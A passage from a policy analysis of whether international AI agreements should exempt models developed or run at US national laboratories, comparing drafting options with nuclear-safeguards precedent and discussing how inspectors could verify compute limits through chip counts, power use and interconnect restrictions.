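*Funding* is disputed for the classifier because neither Anthropic nor the government has published its costs. For the consortium model, the company pays for the computing and the public pays the laboratory scientists who select and review the data. How much of the model's development the public funds depends on what the scientists' time is worth and whether it counts as development.

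Ownership of the fine-tuned model may be split, with the laboratory's changes belonging to the government and everything else to the company. The consortium's members can settle ownership however they like in their agreement. Ownership of the licensed model is harder to determine. A licence does not transfer ownership, but DOE may already have let the contractor claim the copyright. Something similar happens with the laboratories' scientific papers. White-Horton and Lane's *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US* carries a notice naming UT-Battelle, the contractor that runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as the author, and the government keeps only a permanent licence.

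*Control* of a commercial model on a classified machine depends on the contract and on where the model runs. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, about a classified deployment for the Pentagon, OpenAI said it was unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work. The models in that deployment run only in the cloud, and OpenAI keeps "full discretion over our safety stack", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI's Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*. OpenAI can also update the classifiers that check how people use the models. It could not do that remotely on Venado, so the same company can have much more control over one classified deployment than over another. Fine-tuning strengthens the laboratory's position, because the company may never see the new version, but the laboratory may still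 need permission to keep using the original weights. The positions are reversed with the licensed model, which the company runs from day to day, while the laboratory may be able to forbid some uses or end the licence.

The classifier's purpose is disputed because it both supports NNSA's work against the spread of nuclear weapons and helps Anthropic enforce its own rules. The consortium model supports public research, but a company could also download it to develop a commercial product, such as a shampoo.

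The sample clause would probably exempt the model that a laboratory trained from scratch, which is the only one that does well on nearly every test. Because licensing a model does not change who developed it, the clause might also exempt the licensed copy, even though that copy does no government work.

### The case for an exemption

A government that wanted its laboratories' models exempt could argue as follows:

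1. Governments will not open their weapons work to foreign inspectors.
2. How a state defends itself is for that state to decide.
3. Nobody can separate the secrets in a model's training data from its weights.
4. Without an exemption, an agreement would therefore expose secrets, or the states that matter most would refuse to join.

Good evidence supports the claim about weapons work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Title 22 of the U.S. Code bars IAEA inspections under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens the agency's access, at any DOE or Pentagon site "of direct national security significance". AI rules often have similar exceptions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds exclusions for defence and national security across its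 sample, and finds that the rules governing AI in those fields are frequently unpublished. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

The premise holds for unrestricted access, but governments have accepted narrow inspections of very sensitive things. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), experts built a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons they gave off. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and allows short-notice inspections of any facility in any member state, with no right of refusal, as Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions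 on Frontier AI Research*. No state has ever requested such an inspection, so the provision is weak evidence of what would happen at a weapons laboratory.

The appeal to sovereignty explains why a state may refuse to join an agreement, but not why a state that has joined should be free of the limits it accepted. Arms control treaties would be pointless if they left out the weapons that governments own. The appeal also rests on a premise about defence, so it supports at most a use-based exemption and cannot justify exempting a laboratory's model of battery chemistry.

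The claim about secret data is the most persuasive of the four. Training makes a model more likely to reproduce its training data, and someone who holds the weights can query it as often as they like. Even with the two-number corrosion model, an inspector who saw the humidity weight rise from 0.1 to 0.16 would learn that damp air damages the alloy. The United States faced a similar problem with physical material when it offered surplus weapons material for inspection. *Offering excess US fissile materials for IAEA safeguards* puts more than 100 tonnes of it in a separate category because it was "in classified forms". A factory can melt a secret component into plain metal, but there is no equally dependable way to remove one fact from a model. A laboratory that has stored its changes in a separate file can withhold them, but then the inspector sees only the company's model.

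The best reply is that an inspector may not need the weights. If an agreement limits how much computation a state may use for training, the inspector mainly has to know how much computation the chips could have done. Some draft agreements go further. Under the draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an international body that monitors a training run can request saved copies of the model, including the finished one. A weapons laboratory could hardly agree to that for a model trained on its secrets.

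The conclusion is too broad because the premises support only keeping secret weights away from inspectors. A laboratory could have that protection and still be bound by a limit on training.

### The case against an exemption

Opponents can argue that an exemption for "the model" could also exempt the version its developer sells to the public. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe describe a wider form of this problem. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian forms are nearly indistinguishable, and inspections close enough to tell them apart would expose military and industrial secrets. They would like leading states and companies to make military AI visibly different, for instance by requiring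 separate hardware or safety protocols. The laboratories' collaborations mostly do the opposite, because their appeal is that scientists get the models everyone else uses. A supporter can reply that the exemption need cover only the laboratory's copy, which would answer this objection fairly well.

A company could also move its training to a laboratory. Suppose an agreement forbids a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations. The company sends its code and data to a laboratory, the contractor's staff start the run on a government computer, and the company takes a licence to the resulting model. Under the sample clause, the government has arguably developed the model. Supporters of the exemption can reply that the government would have to cooperate and that the laboratories lack powerful enough computers. Venado would need more than 15 years for such a run.

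This reply may not hold for long, because the laboratories are getting much larger machines and a government that wants its companies to lead has good reason to help them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led public-private partnership to develop frontier AI. Under an owner-based exemption, a project like that could be the largest in the world and still fall outside the agreement.

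Writers on verification tend to treat state projects as their main concern. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that states will be involved in major AI projects and that the most serious cheating would come from well-resourced states. Scher's later paper lists covert state projects, such as "a secret Manhattan Project", first among possible violators. The sample clause would let a government run such a project openly. Scher also wants special monitoring of "high-risk organizations", identified by their expertise and resources. A national laboratory could qualify under this approach without anyone having to decide whether its contractor is part of the government.

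Finally, every other state would be entitled to read the clause the same way. If the United States claimed a contractor's model as its own, another country could claim the models of a company in which it held most of the shares. That country might exempt its whole AI industry while the United States exempted a few laboratories. A defender could answer that negotiators would foresee this and write a narrower clause. They probably would, but that is a reason to change the sample clause.

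Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject AI arms control altogether. They expect China to sign an agreement, cheat, and benefit from American compliance. If they are right, the wording of an exemption matters less than it seems, because a state that intends to cheat does not need one. In a section they say Claude largely wrote, they also argue that computing time, weights and engineering talent are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". This is fair for weights but too strong for computing, since Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips immediately if states let them in. However, Scher and Thiergart assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and nothing like that exists for AI.

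### Drafting a narrower exemption

Drafters could replace the sample clause with one of these three rules:

- **Copy:** the agreement does not apply to a copy of a model on a government's own computer, but applies to every other copy.
- **Exclusive use:** the agreement does not apply to a model that only governments use.
- **Departure:** the agreement does not apply to a model trained at a government laboratory until its weights, or anything derived from them, leave the site.

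| Model | Copy | Exclusive use | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged commercial model | Laboratory's copy exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |
| Fine-tuned on secret data | Exempt | Exempt while only the government uses it | Exempt while it stays |
| Safety classifier | Not exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |
| Consortium model | Government's copies exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt after release |
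| Trained by a laboratory | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Licensed to a company | Laboratory's copy exempt | Neither copy exempt | Neither copy exempt |

Exempting only the laboratory's copy of a model keeps the commercial copy under regulation and inspectors out of the laboratory. Two nearly identical files then fall under different rules, but this does little harm because inspectors can examine the commercial one. The rule's weakness is that it exempts anything done on a government computer. A company could carry out an otherwise forbidden training run there, and the run would be exempt until the company moved its copy of the model to its own computers.

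The exclusive-use rule resembles the law on state ships. It stops a company from profiting from an exempt model, but a laboratory that used its model for a single private sponsor would lose the exemption, which seems harsh. Other states would also have difficulty checking who uses a model on a classified network. The rule works better combined with the copy rule, so that it exempts only copies that only the government uses.

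The effect of the departure rule depends on what "derived" means. The term should cover a file of changes to the model and probably a distilled model, or a laboratory could release either and keep the exemption. But a weapons model might help to write a public report on alloys, and a company might later train its own model on that report along with millions of others. If the company's model counted as derived, the laboratory could lose its exemption by publishing ordinary science. Drafters could limit the term to models trained on outputs that the laboratory supplied for that purpose.

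If the agreement starts to apply only on the day the weights leave the laboratory, a company can have the laboratory carry out a forbidden training run and then submit the finished model to inspection, when it is too late to stop the run. To prevent this, the agreement would have to apply to the original run as well. The laboratory would then need to keep records of every run from the start, in case it later wanted to license the result.

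A fourth possibility is to exempt places instead of models, by listing the facilities that inspectors may not enter. Nuclear inspections provide a long-running precedent.

### How the United States keeps nuclear sites off the inspectors' list

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA *safeguards* (accounting and inspection) on all their peaceful nuclear activities. The United States and the other recognised nuclear powers have no such duty. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, industrial countries without the bomb objected to this in the 1960s, and President Johnson offered in 1967 to open American sites voluntarily. The resulting agreement dates from 1977 and took effect in 1980. Its stated aim was to show other countries that inspections would not put them at a commercial disadvantage.

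The agreement, which the Federation of American Scientists has published in full, works like this:

1. The United States gives the IAEA a list of facilities "not associated with activities with direct national security significance". It alone decides which ones qualify.
2. The IAEA chooses facilities from the list.
3. Each chosen facility accounts for its nuclear material, and inspectors check the accounts with their own measurements.
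4. The United States may remove a facility from the list whenever it sees fit. It normally has to give notice first, but not in "exceptional circumstances". Safeguards on the material inside then end.

The United States can also object to individual inspectors and require inspectors to study sensitive design information on American premises without taking it away.

Buildings at national laboratories can be on the list of US facilities eligible for IAEA inspection. White-Horton and Lane report that the list had some 300 facilities in about 2017. DOE had 29 of them, including four at Oak Ridge. The IAEA was regularly visiting only one DOE site, a plutonium store at Savannah River in South Carolina. From 1994 DOE had also opened storage vaults at weapons sites, including Hanford and the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, after declaring the material in them surplus to defence needs. Inspectors could enter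 these vaults without getting access to the secret work around them.

The exclusion can also apply to privately owned sites. Under *National security exclusion*, a Pentagon purchasing rule in DFARS, a contractor may notify the Pentagon that it has to report an activity under the Additional Protocol. An official then works out how to give the IAEA access safely, or justifies excluding it from "that location". Because the exclusion depends on the activity rather than on who owns the building, nobody has to decide whether the contractor is part of the government. An AI agreement could copy this approach directly.

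The Pentagon can also use *managed access*, a less drastic option than exclusion, in which the hosts let inspectors in but keep secrets out of their sight. An earlier Department of Defense instruction required managed access on every visit, and exclusion only where managed access would not be enough. For a laboratory's computer, this might mean letting inspectors walk among the racks with every screen switched off.

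The nuclear precedent has a serious limit, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States have nuclear weapons. A weapons plant closed to inspectors therefore does not undermine US commitments under the treaty. An agreement to limit AI training would apply to the United States itself, and a laboratory closed to inspectors would be an obvious place to break it. A list of facilities open to inspection that one state can change at will was good enough for a voluntary offer, but it would be a poor basis for mutual restraint.

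Weights are also much harder to account for than plutonium. If ten kilograms of plutonium leave an inspected vault for a secret site, the accounts come up ten kilograms short, but copying a file of weights leaves the original in place, so nothing appears to be missing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that no physical constraint like those on nuclear material stops people from copying weights. Under the safeguards agreement, the United States must normally tell the IAEA before it withdraws material, but an equivalent duty for weights would depend on trust.

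Chips are more like plutonium, because a chip can be in only one place at a time. An agreement could therefore let each state close a few named facilities to inspectors, provided the chips inside stay below an agreed total computing speed. A limit slightly above the speed of Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, would let the laboratory keep its work secret, but a frontier training run that a company started there would not finish until the 2040s. The American nuclear list names the sites that are open to inspectors, so a new site is closed until somebody adds it. An AI list should name the closed sites instead, so that new data centres are open by default.

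### What an inspector could check at a classified laboratory

To enforce such a ceiling, inspectors would need access to the computer hall, or at least to its entrances. Scher and Thiergart suggest counting the chips, checking their identity numbers, and installing cameras and monitored entrances so that nobody can add or remove chips unseen. None of this requires access to the weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that inspectors could compare the building with its plans, as the IAEA already does at nuclear plants, to look for hidden rooms that could hold a second cluster.

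Electricity use gives a rough check on the number of chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each, so 2,560 similar chips would draw about 3.3 megawatts. An extra 100,000 chips would be noticeable, but an extra 50 would add only 2% to the power draw. Venado also contains other kinds of chips, which Scher and Thiergart warn makes the comparison difficult. Some checks don't require entering the site. Scher and colleagues borrow wording from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which let each side monitor the other by satellite and barred both from interfering.

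Inspectors could also limit the connections between chips. In a large training run, groups of chips repeatedly send each other a correction for every weight. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a machine into groups of about 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. For the imaginary model with 1 trillion weights, one exchange of 16-bit corrections is 16 trillion bits. A link of 400 gigabits a second carries that in 40 seconds. A link of one megabit a second would need about 185 days, or 12 days if engineers could compress each correction to a single bit. Ordinary questions and answers are much smaller and would still get through.

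This would cause trouble on Venado, because simulations of materials or weapons also need fast links across the whole machine. A laboratory would probably have to put its AI chips in a separate hall. Scher and Thiergart recommend separating AI from other important computing anyway, since an emergency shutdown would otherwise stop both.

Slow links would not prevent small amounts of training. A single group of 128 of Venado's chips, at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, performs about 5 × 10^16 operations a second. It could fine-tune a model on 10 million tokens of secret weapons reports in about 20 minutes, if the job fitted in its memory. It would take about 23 days to reach the cap of 10^23 operations on further training in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and about 300 years to match the imaginary company's original run.

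Inspectors would need more than a count of chips to find out what the chips had done. They could repeat small parts of a declared training run and compare the results, but this requires the data and a computer that both sides trust. It is hard to imagine the United States and China both trusting any machine with American weapons reports. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster without such a processor. The record would provide raw evidence of how the chips were used, but someone would still have to judge whether the work was allowed.

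For further evidence, Scher suggests placing full-time auditors inside high-risk organisations, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. He also suggests using AI software that reads an organisation's code and reports nothing except possible violations. At a weapons laboratory, the auditor would need a security clearance, and other countries might not trust anyone the United States was willing to clear. Foreign governments would also need to know that the software had read the right code.

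Some research would escape all these checks. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Inspectors also couldn't reliably detect a laboratory that spends 20 minutes fine-tuning a model on secret reports. An agreement would therefore lose little by exempting such small adaptations, but it would lose far more by exempting a laboratory's large training runs, because inspectors could find those by counting chips.
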